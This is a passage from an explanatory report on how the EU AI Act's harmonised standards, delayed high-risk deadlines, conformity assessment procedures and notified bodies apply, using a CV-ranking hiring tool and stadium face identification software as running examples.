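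The standard, which CEN-CENELEC announced with the words "This standard changes everything", is a real improvement for compliance managers who previously had to interpret Article 17 alone. Rejected applicants will notice much less difference. Smaller providers may not need all of it, since the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets all small and medium-sized companies, rather than only the smallest, meet the quality management duty in a simplified way.

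CEN and CENELEC had approved the text of EN 18286 by early summer 2026, which settled its content. They published it in July, so providers could buy and use it. The standard took legal effect only when it was cited in the EU's Official Journal, which the Commission announced on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). A provider that adopted it in August had useful guidance but no presumption of conformity. Accounts that date the standard to October usually mean its citation.

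### The rest of the European programme

The European Parliament's research service reported on 21 October 2026 that all the other harmonised standards for high-risk systems were still in development. CEN and CENELEC had been aiming to have the key ones ready by the end of the year. The table lists the nine main subjects, the number of the draft covering each, and what a measurable criterion would have to settle for the CV tool.

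| Subject | Article | Draft | What a measurable criterion would settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | How likely and how serious wrongful rejections can be before the provider must change the tool |
| Data quality | 10 | prEN 18284 | How closely the training CVs must resemble those of real applicants, for example in occupation and language |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | Whether to compare all applicants (0.83) or qualified ones (0.70), and the lowest acceptable ratio |
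| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Which events the tool must record, and in how much detail |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-1 | Which error rates the instructions must give, and for which groups |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-1 | What share of planted errors recruiters must catch, and how many correct results they may overturn |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18229-2 | The measure, the test CVs and the minimum score |
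| Robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 | How far a score may move when only the layout or wording of a CV changes |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Which attacks testers must try, such as hidden text in a CV, and how many may succeed |

A list of required items would cover much of what a standard for logging and transparency needs, and two assessors could check it with little disagreement. Bias and accuracy are much harder to standardise, because any number a standard sets would benefit some applicants over others. For cybersecurity, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives providers a partial alternative. A high-risk system that meets that law's essential requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, to the extent that the declaration of conformity covers it. However, the Cyber Resilience Act also needs standards of its own.

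Outsiders cannot easily tell how many measurable criteria the drafts contain. CEN-CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the bodies that cooperate on them until a draft goes out for public comment, a stage called the enquiry. About a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The drafts have changed since then, so these findings are weak evidence of their present state. The Joint Research Centre's earlier concession that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system suggests that the standards will more often give rules for choosing numerical criteria than set the criteria themselves.

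The Commission used a checklist for that review and plans to use it again before it cites a standard. Among other things, the checklist requires that:

- the wording leave no room for arbitrary choices
- tests be reproducible and suitable for showing objectively that a system meets the legal requirements
- the standard avoid interpreting the law
- requirements concern the design and properties of the product, rather than a company's competence or resources.

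The first two criteria favour exact measures and thresholds. The third counts against them, since a committee that writes a minimum ratio of 0.8 into a bias standard has arguably interpreted what the AI Act means by "appropriate". If the committee instead lets each provider set the ratio, it leaves room for arbitrary choices. The checklist does not resolve this conflict, and reviewers could defend either reading.

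The fourth criterion complicates standards for human oversight. A standard can require a screen that shows a recruiter why an applicant scored badly. But whether the recruiter catches mistakes also depends on competence and resources, such as her training and the number of CVs she must check in a day. If the Commission applies this criterion strictly, the standard may cover the override button in detail but barely address whether people use it well.

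As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose language models, which leaves a further gap for providers that build hiring tools on them. It refers developers to a code of practice, a compliance tool that brings no presumption of conformity.

### How the standards fell behind

The Commission made its first request on 22 May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, and set a deadline of April 2025. The Act's final text appeared in the Official Journal in July 2024, so the experts had spent more than half of the allotted time drafting standards for a law that could still change.

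The schedule was also short compared with the usual pace of European standards. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) puts the average time for a European standard at six years. The Commission was relying on JTC 21 to produce a whole set in 23 months, on one of the most disputed subjects that European standards bodies have taken on. EN 18286 was published about 38 months after the request, more than a year past the deadline but still much faster than average, if the average counts from a similar starting point.

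JTC 21's size slowed agreement. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, describes it as the largest and most inclusive committee that anyone in the standards community has seen, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries. International standards did not always fit the Act, though adopting them might have saved time. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that JTC 21 declined to develop two key standards jointly with the international bodies ISO and IEC. That was probably the right choice, given what the Commission later concluded about ISO/IEC 42001, but it left the committee with more to write.

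After the first deadline passed, the European Commission replaced its request in June 2025 with an amended one that took account of the final Act. The new deadline was August 2025. Two months was probably too short to fix the drafts, because the Commission's review in February had found problems with their basic structure. CEN and CENELEC missed the new deadline too.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the work. The group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the larger working groups for information and final comments. The boards also shortened the approval process. Normally a draft goes to public enquiry, the members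 of CEN and CENELEC hold a formal vote, and the organisations ratify the result. Under the new arrangement, a draft with a positive enquiry result could skip the vote. Any comments from the enquiry would be left for the next version of the standard.

Smith reports heated disputes among the experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. The objections are understandable, because anyone with the time can join a working group's discussions, but a few people decide what the others will comment on. A trade union or consumer organisation with one expert for several drafts is less likely to be represented among those few than a company with a full-time standards team. Postponing comments is a more serious problem. If a statistician pointed out during the enquiry that a bias test gives unreliable results for small groups, CEN-CENELEC could publish the flawed test and fix it later,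 and providers would meanwhile design their products around it.

CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary, that it had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, and that every draft would still go through an open enquiry. This partly answers the criticism, since people outside the drafting group can comment. But an enquiry has less influence if nobody has to act on the comments before publication. The Commission could still refuse to cite a flawed standard, which gives the drafters a reason to fix the worst problems early.

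At its plenary meeting in Copenhagen, JTC 21 presented a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The newsletter cautioned that the dates would change as the working groups progressed.

### Why the high-risk duties start later

The missing standards were a problem for lawmakers because the duties for Annex III systems, which include hiring software, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. On 24 July 2026, the European Union published Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts, by a year, to 2 August 2028.

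Recital 2 of the regulation justifies the changes by citing a compliance burden that was "heavier than expected", which it attributes to "the delayed preparation of standards" and the late establishment of national governance and conformity assessment frameworks. It adds that stakeholders had asked for more help and clarification, and says the changes should not reduce protection. That last claim holds for the text of the duties, but it is harder to accept in the case of people who apply for jobs between August 2026 and December 2027, because they go without the Act's high-risk protections for those 16 months.

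In November 2025, the Commission proposed a more flexible start. The duties for Annex III systems would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other adequate support were available, and those for Annex I systems twelve months after. The dates in 2027 and 2028 would have been the latest possible start dates. Parliament and the Council dropped the link to standards and made the two dates fixed.

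Linking the law's start date to the standards would have spared providers from complying before they knew how. It would also have made the start of a public law depend partly on the pace of a private committee, some of whose members work for companies that would benefit from a delay. Delays could have happened without bad faith, because a committee that works by consensus slows down whenever a few participants keep raising objections. Fixed dates remove the incentive to delay and let companies plan, but they don't make the standards arrive on time.

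The new timetable leaves some room for delay. If CEN-CENELEC published the remaining standards by the end of December 2026 and the Commission took about three months to cite them, as it did with EN 18286, providers of hiring software would have roughly eight months with the cited texts before their duties began. Any further delay would shorten that period, which is already not long for a provider that learns from the standard that it needs different test data.

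The regulation creates more work for the standards bodies as well. Under Recital 21, the Commission should request, "without undue delay", further documents for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and a product safety law. A manufacturer of AI-controlled lifts could then follow one combined set of instructions. But these documents should build on harmonised standards already cited in the Official Journal, and so far only one has been cited for the AI Act. The regulation also changes some assessment procedures and the way authorities designate notified bodies.

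### Who should choose the thresholds

How long a locking part should be is a technical question, but answering it requires a value judgement about how small the risk of an open door should be. Few people object to engineers making that judgement, because passengers and manufacturers both want the door to stay shut. Standards for hiring involve conflicting interests. A minimum ratio for qualified women changes who gets an interview when the number of interviews is fixed, and a higher accuracy threshold may push small vendors out of the market. Experts can work out these consequences, but choosing between them requires a value judgement.

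Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, objects to leaving such choices to JTC 21. In a complaint to the European Ombudsman in July 2025, it argued that a few large companies dominate the drafting of AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings, require consultants to name their clients, and improve the representation of society's interests. The group argues that harmonised standards should meet the same openness requirements as other law, because the EU's Court of Justice treated them as part of EU law in its 2016 *James Elliott Construction* judgment.

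In its reply, the Commission defended the role of industry, arguing that companies have the technical knowledge needed to turn legal requirements into specifications and are the main users of those specifications. The complainant had suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission argued that applying such rules to JTC 21 would exclude every expert from a company that provides AI systems. This is a strong objection to banning people with conflicts of interest, but it hardly applies to disclosing who they work for, which would exclude nobody.

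The two sides also disagree about the facts. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. That seems to contradict the claim of domination, but the results are on a platform that requires a login. The "independent" category could also include consultants who work for companies, which is why the complainant wanted to know their clients. Nor does a headcount measure influence, because an expert who attends every meeting and writes the first draft shapes a standard more than several who comment once. The Commission holds no official figures on participation and no list of the experts' employers.

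Public interest organisations take part in the committee, and some lead groups within it. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, also takes part, which matters for any standard on bias. The EU gives the four main public interest organisations about €4.2 million a year on average, but this covers all their standards work, from toys to construction products. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures and the cost of taking part still limit what they can contribute.

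Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. They explain the law to the experts and point out problems, but do not write the text. The Commission then reviews each finished standard and decides whether to cite it. Afterwards, a member state or the European Parliament can still formally object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

These checks work better against a standard that clearly falls short of the law than against a threshold that is merely debatable. The Commission says it is responsible for ensuring that a standard meets the legal requirements, but may not interfere with the technical content of one that does. Suppose JTC 21 chose to compare selection rates among all applicants rather than among qualified ones. Both choices are compatible with the word "appropriate", so the Commission might find nothing to correct. The committee would then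 have settled a political question without a vote by any elected body.

### How much of the process the public can see

In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. The case was brought by Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, two organisations that campaign for public access to information. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, and it considers a standard part of EU law once the Official Journal cites it. EN 18286 has therefore qualified since October 2026, but the drafts on bias and accuracy do not yet qualify. This means people can insist on seeing a threshold once it has legal effect, but not while the committee is still choosing it.

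The Commission argues that minutes, agendas and experts' contributions fall outside the ruling, and that releasing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. The concern is understandable for drafts, because the standards bodies sell their documents, but it is less obvious why releasing a list of participants would reduce sales. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took a more cautious view of the law. She pointed out that the court had ruled on finished standards and had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

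The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) cites the code of conduct as evidence that transparency is a principle of standard-setting. But under the same code, participants may not reveal other people's identity or affiliation without their consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. This rule can help experts speak freely and depart from their employer's position, though it also prevents outsiders from noticing when three experts who support the same wording work for the same company.

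CEN-CENELEC told the Ombudsman that it already puts every draft through an enquiry open to all interested parties through the national standards bodies, and that people can comment without being members of those bodies. It also said it had made more effort than usual to keep the public informed about its AI work, with a website for JTC 21, a LinkedIn group and the inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. The enquiry is the most valuable of these because outsiders can see the text while CEN-CENELEC can still change it. The October 2025 measures weakened the enquiry by allowing comments to be left for a later version.

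Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it meaningfully reviews the substance of standards, and that it was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

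Two days later the European Ombudsman publicised that request in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The decision mostly supports the Commission's conduct, and its suggestions are not binding, though the headline alone could suggest a defeat for the Commission. The decision is useful to campaigners because an independent office has treated the secrecy of the drafting process as a problem the Commission can address.

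### Common specifications as an alternative

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission may also write the technical rules itself, as common specifications. Following them gives the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. The Commission may adopt them if no suitable standard is likely to be cited within a reasonable time and the standards bodies have, for example, missed their deadline or delivered standards that do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. Providers may use another solution, but must justify that it is at least equivalent.

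Common specifications would address some of the criticism of JTC 21. Representatives of the member states would vote on them, anyone could read them for free, and the Commission would answer to Parliament for a disputed threshold. The Commission would still have to find people who know how to test hiring software, and many of them work for the same companies. Its officials would also face the same conflict between fairness measures as the committee. As a public authority, the Commission would have more legitimacy than the committee to choose between 0.83 and 0.70, but it would have no better evidence for its choice.

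The two missed deadlines in 2025 gave the Commission an opportunity to use this power. The European Ombudsman asked in September 2025 whether it would, and the Commission answered in February 2026 that it had no such plans "at this stage". It preferred to support JTC 21, citing the value of technical knowledge and consensus between industry and society, and said it could issue guidance to fill gaps in the meantime. Guidance is quicker to produce, but following it brings no presumption of conformity. The Commission said it would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. Waiting until then is risky, because after receiving, reviewing and rejecting a standard, the Commission might have little time to write a replacement before December 2027.

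On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation that would change the system for all products. The Brussels Times reports that the proposal aims to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission may use common specifications. It would also let standards bodies other than CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI contribute. Adach (2026) adds in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the proposal contains new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness, and welcomes it on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which expects open-source communities to benefit.

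Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal, so it may come too late for the first set of AI standards. Even with the four-year target, a standard requested in May 2023 would have been ready in May 2027, nine months after the original deadline for hiring software to comply.

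## Conformity assessment: when providers may judge their own systems

The late standards also affect who checks an AI system before it goes on sale. A provider of face identification software may assess its own product if it follows a full set of harmonised standards. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the product. A provider of hiring software assesses its own product whether or not the standards exist.

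### Finding the right procedure

The European Commission's *Article 43* contains the rules, except for one paragraph that the July 2026 amendment replaced. A provider of a high-risk system can find its procedure by answering up to three questions:

1. Does a product law in Section A of Annex I, such as the one on lifts, cover the system? If so, the provider follows that law's procedure and adds the AI Act's requirements to it, even if Annex III also lists the system.
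2. If not, is it a biometric system, such as one that identifies people or reads their emotions from their faces? If it isn't, the provider uses internal control, under Annex VI.
3. If it is biometric, has the provider fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications for the requirements on the system itself? If so, it may choose between internal control and a notified body. If not, it needs a notified body, under Annex VII.

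Products in Section B, such as vehicles and machinery, are outside this procedure.

No Section A law covers the CV-ranking tool and it isn't biometric, so the provider uses internal control.

Suppose another company sells face identification software to football stadiums. Its answer to the third question is no, because EN 18286 does not cover the requirements on the system itself. The company would need a notified body, even if it later applied every standard except the one on bias. If the Commission cites a standard but restricts part of it, the notified body has to assess only that part.

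The company may choose any notified body, unless the buyer is a police, immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution. In those cases the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, so the same authority may approve a system and later have to investigate it.

Software that looks for tumours in scans falls under medical device law. According to MDCG (2025), the coordination group of national medical device authorities, AI software in Class IIa or above needs assessment by a notified body, which makes it high-risk. Software that informs a diagnosis normally belongs in one of those classes. The notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the usual device assessment, and the manufacturer can keep one technical file for both sets of requirements. The same software is not high-risk by this route if a hospital makes it for its own use under the in-house exemption.

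| System | Assessor without a full set of AI standards | Assessor if the provider applies a full set |
|---|---|---|
| CV-ranking tool | The provider | The provider |
| Face identification for a stadium | A notified body | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Face identification for the police | The market surveillance authority | The provider or that authority, as the provider prefers |
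| Tumour-detection software | A notified body | A notified body |

Some systems will not go through any of these procedures at first. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market only once its design changes significantly. A single sale before the start date exempts later sales of the same model. A provider that launches its CV tool in November 2027 could sell it unassessed in 2031, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Most hiring software changes often, so the exemption may not last long, but it gives providers a reason to describe a change as minor.

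A system must be assessed again after a substantial modification. Changes that result from a system's learning after sale don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A CV-screening tool that is retrained every month on recruiters' decisions could therefore keep its original assessment for years.

### What the provider checks under Annex VI

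Internal control consists of three checks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, a copy of the legal text. The provider:

- verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17
- examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements
- verifies that the development process and the monitoring after sale are consistent with that documentation.

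For the CV tool, a compliance manager could use EN 18286 for the first check. For the second, she would read the test results and decide whether finding 44 per cent of qualified applicants is "appropriate" accuracy. For the third, she might ask the engineers whether they trained the tool on the data described in the file, and whether anyone is ready to collect results from employers.

Annex VI does not require the person who carries out its three checks to repeat a test or to be independent of the team that built the tool. If all three checks succeed, the provider can declare conformity and start selling. Jacobs and colleagues note that Annex VI requires only one assessment of the quality management system. The provider must still monitor its product, but no outsider reviews that monitoring unless a market surveillance authority decides to.

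### What a notified body checks under Annex VII

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the provider applies for separate assessments of its quality management system and the AI system. It must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body, so it cannot apply to several and keep the most favourable result.

The notified body first decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17, and gives its reasons. It then examines the technical documentation, with full access to the training, validation and testing data where its task requires it. It can ask for more evidence or tests, and run its own tests where necessary.

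If the system conforms, the notified body issues a certificate, which may include conditions. Otherwise, it refuses to issue one and explains why in detail. If the problem is the training data, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.

After issuing a certificate, the notified body periodically audits the provider to make sure that it still follows its approved procedures. The notified body may also visit the premises and retest certified systems. The provider must report any planned change that could affect compliance, and the notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

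Suppose the stadium software makes more false matches at night, and the provider's monitoring shows this but nobody acts on it. An auditor who reads the records could find the problem and demand an explanation. Under Annex VI, people outside the company might never see those records.

Annex VII also has weak points. It doesn't specify how often "periodic" audits take place, and a notified body can issue a certificate without running any tests itself if it is satisfied with the provider's.

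### How the German accreditation staff mapped the procedures

Jacobs and colleagues work for DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, but wrote in their own names. For their July 2026 analysis, they built a table with every assessment procedure as a row and every product category as a column. They marked which procedures each product law allows and numbered the alternatives.

Most of the procedures come from eight standard modules that EU product laws share:

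| Module | What happens | Compulsory audits of the quality system |
|---|---|---|
| A | The manufacturer checks design and production itself | None |
| B | A notified body examines the design or a specimen | None |
| C | The manufacturer ensures that its products match the design approved under B | None |
| D | A notified body approves and monitors quality control in production | Production only |
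| E | A notified body approves and monitors final inspection and testing | Final checks only |
| F | A notified body checks products against the approved design | None |
| G | A notified body examines a single product | None |
| H | A notified body approves and monitors quality control from design to final testing | Full |

Some modules have variants. C2, for example, adds product checks at random intervals, and H1 adds a design examination to module H. A company that makes safety components for lifts, such as door locks, can choose B with C2, B with E, or H.

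Jacobs and colleagues found that Annex VII largely mirrors module H1, but that few of the product laws offer that module. Many products can instead go through modules B, C, F or G, none of which requires an audit of the provider's organisation.

That makes sense for a door lock, because a lock that survives a million cycles in the laboratory will behave much like the next one off the production line. An AI system that keeps learning may behave differently a year after its test. Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single inspection is inconclusive for such a system, or for one whose workings nobody can fully follow. An assessor also needs to know how the provider notices and handles unexpected behaviour, and has to check again later. Their argument is strongest for systems that learn after sale. If the provider freezes the model, the version on sale is the one the assessor tested, although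 the people and conditions it encounters may still change.

Jacobs and colleagues also looked for products that avoid high-risk status altogether. The most serious case is custom-made medical software, because the AI Act has no fallback rule for dangerous devices that need no outside assessment. They think lawmakers probably did not intend this gap, and want it corrected urgently. The July amendment left the gap open and added a narrower exclusion for products that need an outside assessment only because of risks, such as radio interference, that don't affect health or safety.

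Whether the AI Act treats AI in toys as high-risk is a harder legal question. Under the 2009 toy directive, a manufacturer that applies harmonised standards uses module A, which requires no outside body. A manufacturer that doesn't apply them must use modules B and C. Read literally, the AI Act might never treat AI in toys assessed under module A as high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues reject this reading because Article 43 contains a special rule for manufacturers who avoid a notified body by applying standards, and the rule would be pointless if their products were never high-risk.

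The amendment supports them. In Recital 20, the European Union explains that high-risk status does not take away a manufacturer's right to use a standards-based procedure. This explanation would be unnecessary if using the procedure removed the status.

### Whether the warning about Article 43(3) still holds

Article 43(3) governs AI in products covered by Section A. In its original form, it let notified bodies examine the AI system's data and test the system, but required no assessment of the provider's quality management system unless the product law required one. In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding that assessment and deleting the provisions on data and testing.

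Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would reverse the problem. Under module H, which relies on quality assurance, a notified body could approve the organisation without anyone having to test its AI. The certification company BSI (2026), itself a notified body, made a similar objection, fearing that biased or incomplete datasets would go unnoticed. It asked lawmakers to restore the deleted provisions. BSI earns money from such assessments, but it was right on the main point that the proposal removed the provisions giving notified bodies access to the data.

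Parliament and the Council restored them. The version that the European Union adopted in July 2026 requires an assessment of the quality management system and applies Annex VII's rules on data access, further tests and periodic audits. The warning therefore no longer applies to the adopted law. The new paragraph also resolves much of the complaint about modules B, C, F and G, because a notified body must now also assess the provider's organisation, even where the module alone would not require it.

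A narrower version of the concern remains, because a notified body can still rely on the provider's own tests if it finds them satisfactory. Manufacturers may also avoid the notified body if their product law allows it and they apply harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Nobody can use that option yet, because neither exists. Once they do, a toy manufacturer could assess both its toy and the AI inside it.

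The adopted text is unclear about how this option fits with the rest of the paragraph. It applies Annex VII's rules on quality management, which describe what a notified body does, but also states that high-risk status alone does not oblige a manufacturer to use a notified body. Recital 20 suggests that a manufacturer using the standards route would not need one for its quality management system either, though confirmation from the Commission would be useful.

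### The case for letting providers assess themselves

*Recital 125* of the EU AI Act explains why lawmakers chose internal control for most Annex III systems, citing the "current experience" of product safety certifiers and the different nature of the risks. A body experienced in testing lifts, for example, may know little about discrimination in hiring. The recital limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase", so it presents self-assessment as an arrangement that lawmakers could revisit.

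Cost is another argument, though the recital contains no figures. Suppose an outside assessment costs €50,000. A provider with 200 customers could recover that by charging each €250, while a provider with five customers would have to charge each €10,000. Compulsory outside assessment could therefore favour large companies, even if their tools are no better.

Outside assessment can also delay improvements. If the CV tool's provider discovered that the tool marks applicants down for part-time work, under self-assessment it could release a corrected version after its own checks. Under Annex VII, it would first have to tell the notified body and wait for a decision, while employers kept using the faulty version.

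The provider also knows its product better than an outside assessor does. Its engineers may remember that one employer supplied most of the training data, which an outsider might take weeks to discover. A provider that passes its own assessment can still be held liable for a bad product. Jacobs and colleagues caution that the CE marking, by which a manufacturer declares that its product complies with EU law, does not protect against product liability claims. Liability is a better safeguard for medical software than for hiring software, because EU product liability law mainly covers injury, damaged property and lost data, and an applicant who never got an interview has little to claim under it.

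### The case against

A provider that knows of a fault may have a financial reason not to act on it. The compliance manager who reviews the CV tool works for a company that has already paid to develop it and may have promised customers a launch date. Deciding that 44 per cent is too low would delay the company's income, and she can accept that figure and let the product go on sale without approval from anyone outside the company.

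The harm may be large by the time a regulator examines the tool. For every 1,000 applicants, it selects 30 fewer qualified women than it would if it treated them like qualified men. If 200 employers each use it on 1,000 applicants a year, 6,000 qualified women will miss an interview in the first year. Few of them will know enough to complain. An outside assessor might have noticed the gap in an afternoon by checking the tool's results before it was sold.

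Outside assessors also have an incentive to be lenient, because the provider chooses and pays the notified body, and a strict one may lose customers. New York's bias audits, one of which used random scores, show that hiring an outsider doesn't guarantee a useful test. But a notified body has to meet legal requirements on competence and independence, and an authority can withdraw its designation, whereas New York's auditors face no comparable controls.

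### How a missing standard changes both cases

The argument that providers can assess their own systems because they know them well depends on having a standard to compare the product with. If a standard specified the measure and the minimum score, the compliance manager would mainly have to report the results honestly, and a regulator could check her work by repeating the test. Without a standard, she also chooses the measure, and could truthfully report only the more favourable ratio of 0.83.

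Without a standard, the arguments about cost and delay become stronger, because an outside assessor has to develop a method and defend it to the provider. The provider cannot prepare for a test it has not seen. It may also look for a lenient assessor. Annex VII prevents it from lodging the same application with more than one notified body, but not from asking several about their methods before it applies.

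The case for outside assessment is also somewhat weaker. A notified body can still catch a false figure, but it cannot show that its own pass mark is right. For face identification, the ISO/IEC 19795 series at least offers an agreed way to measure errors. Suppose two notified bodies both find that the stadium software wrongly flags one spectator in 10,000, or about four people in a crowd of 40,000. One could accept that error rate and the other refuse a certificate, and Annex VII would allow either decision.

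An independent check of the facts seems more valuable when the provider has chosen its own criteria. Article 43 requires a notified body for biometrics when standards are missing, and allows self-assessment for toys only when standards cover everything. But it requires no extra scrutiny for hiring, education or credit scoring when standards are missing. Lawmakers' doubts about certifiers' experience explain this difference better than any difference in the need for a check.

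The Commission can change this without a new law, because Article 43 lets it extend all or part of Annex VII to the other Annex III uses unless Parliament or the Council objects. It must first consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity, which is doubtful for now, and how effective internal control has been at preventing harm. To judge that effectiveness, someone would have to retest a sample of the systems that providers have passed. Providers' paperwork is not enough, since a provider signs a declaration of conformity only after deciding that its system complies.

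## Certification bodies, accreditation and regulators' capacity

If the Commission wanted to extend outside assessment to hiring tools, it would first need enough competent assessors. Providers that already need outside assessment, such as a company selling face identification software to stadiums, may have trouble finding a notified body before their duties begin.

### How a company becomes a notified body

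A testing or certification company that wants to become a notified body applies to its country's notifying authority, the public authority that assesses, designates and monitors these bodies. In the application, the company lists the procedures and kinds of AI system it wants to handle. It attaches its accreditation certificate if it has one. Otherwise, it has to prove its competence with other documents.

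The authority then checks the company against Article 31 of the AI Act. The company must be independent of the providers it assesses and of their competitors, may not sell them advice, and must always have enough staff who understand AI, data and the Act's requirements. If it passes, the authority designates it and informs the Commission and the other member states, a step called notification. They have two weeks to object if the company is accredited, and two months if it relied on other evidence. *Notification*, a guide from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), explains that only bodies notified this way may perform conformity assessments for others under the Act.

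A designation covers only certain AI systems, identified by a list of codes that the European Union added to the Act in July 2026. Some codes refer to product laws, such as the one on medical devices, some to biometric systems, and some to the underlying technology. A company designated for AI in lifts therefore can't use that designation to approve face identification software. The codes don't specify how an authority should test a company's skill in these areas. The Commission plans guidelines on such testing, according to a document on IPEX, a platform through which EU parliaments exchange information.

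### Four accreditation standards, none of them about AI

Jacobs and colleagues list four accreditation standards that matter for the AI Act.

| Standard | Work it covers | What such a body could do with the stadium software |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration | Measure how often the software matches the wrong person |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection | Examine the installation at one stadium, including its cameras and lighting |
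| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Auditing and certifying management systems | Check whether the provider follows its own procedures for updates and complaints |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifying products, processes and services | Weigh the test results, documentation and audit findings, and decide whether the software meets the requirements |

The European association of accreditation bodies prefers ISO/IEC 17065 for Annex VII, which involves more than auditing procedures, but its advice is not binding. Neither the EU nor any member state had made a standard compulsory for Annex VII when Jacobs and colleagues wrote.

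For AI inside other products, the preferred standard depends on the product law. Where a manufacturer chooses module H, which relies on quality assurance, the association often prefers ISO/IEC 17021-1 but also requires auditors to show knowledge of the product. An auditor who knows boats or radio equipment well could meet that requirement with very little knowledge of machine learning.

Accreditation also works best where a published test exists. A laboratory accredited to test door locks has shown that it can run a known test correctly. For the CV tool, an accreditation body could confirm that an assessor applies its own method consistently and keeps proper records. But the assessor who calculates 0.83 and the one who calculates 0.70 could both earn accreditation, since neither method breaks a rule.

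ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certifiers that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. It adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, such as what auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit should take. The standard makes ISO/IEC 42001 certificates more credible as evidence of how a vendor manages AI, but meeting it does not qualify a certifier to assess products or to act as a notified body.

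### How many authorities and notified bodies exist

By December 2026, probably few if any notified bodies had been designated under the AI Act. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that designation could begin only after the EU and the member states had adopted further legal acts, perhaps in early 2027. Its estimate concerns medical devices, so a certifier in another field may have been designated sooner in a country that prepared early.

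The Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to appoint a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. On 17 June 2026, a tracker run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, listed nine of the 27 as having designated both: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Twelve others had a draft law, an announcement or only one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had designated neither.

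Official figures differ slightly because they count national contact points. In March 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found eight on the Commission's list. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, which contains the list, marked three as awaiting a final national decision. The list also left out Denmark, although the Danish law had been in force since August 2025, so it seems to be out of date.

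Some countries have made progress since June. At the end of July the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that it will coordinate the Act's implementation in Germany and supervise product sectors that had no regulator before. Poland's lower house passed a law in June. The total is therefore probably above nine now, but a law that names an authority doesn't show that it has hired specialists or handled an application.

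The delay affects certifiers first, because they must apply for notified-body status in the country where they are established. In June, an Austrian certifier had no authority to apply to. Providers can use a notified body anywhere in the EU, but if only a few countries have designated any, providers from all 27 member states will be waiting for the same assessors.

### The medical device bodies' warnings

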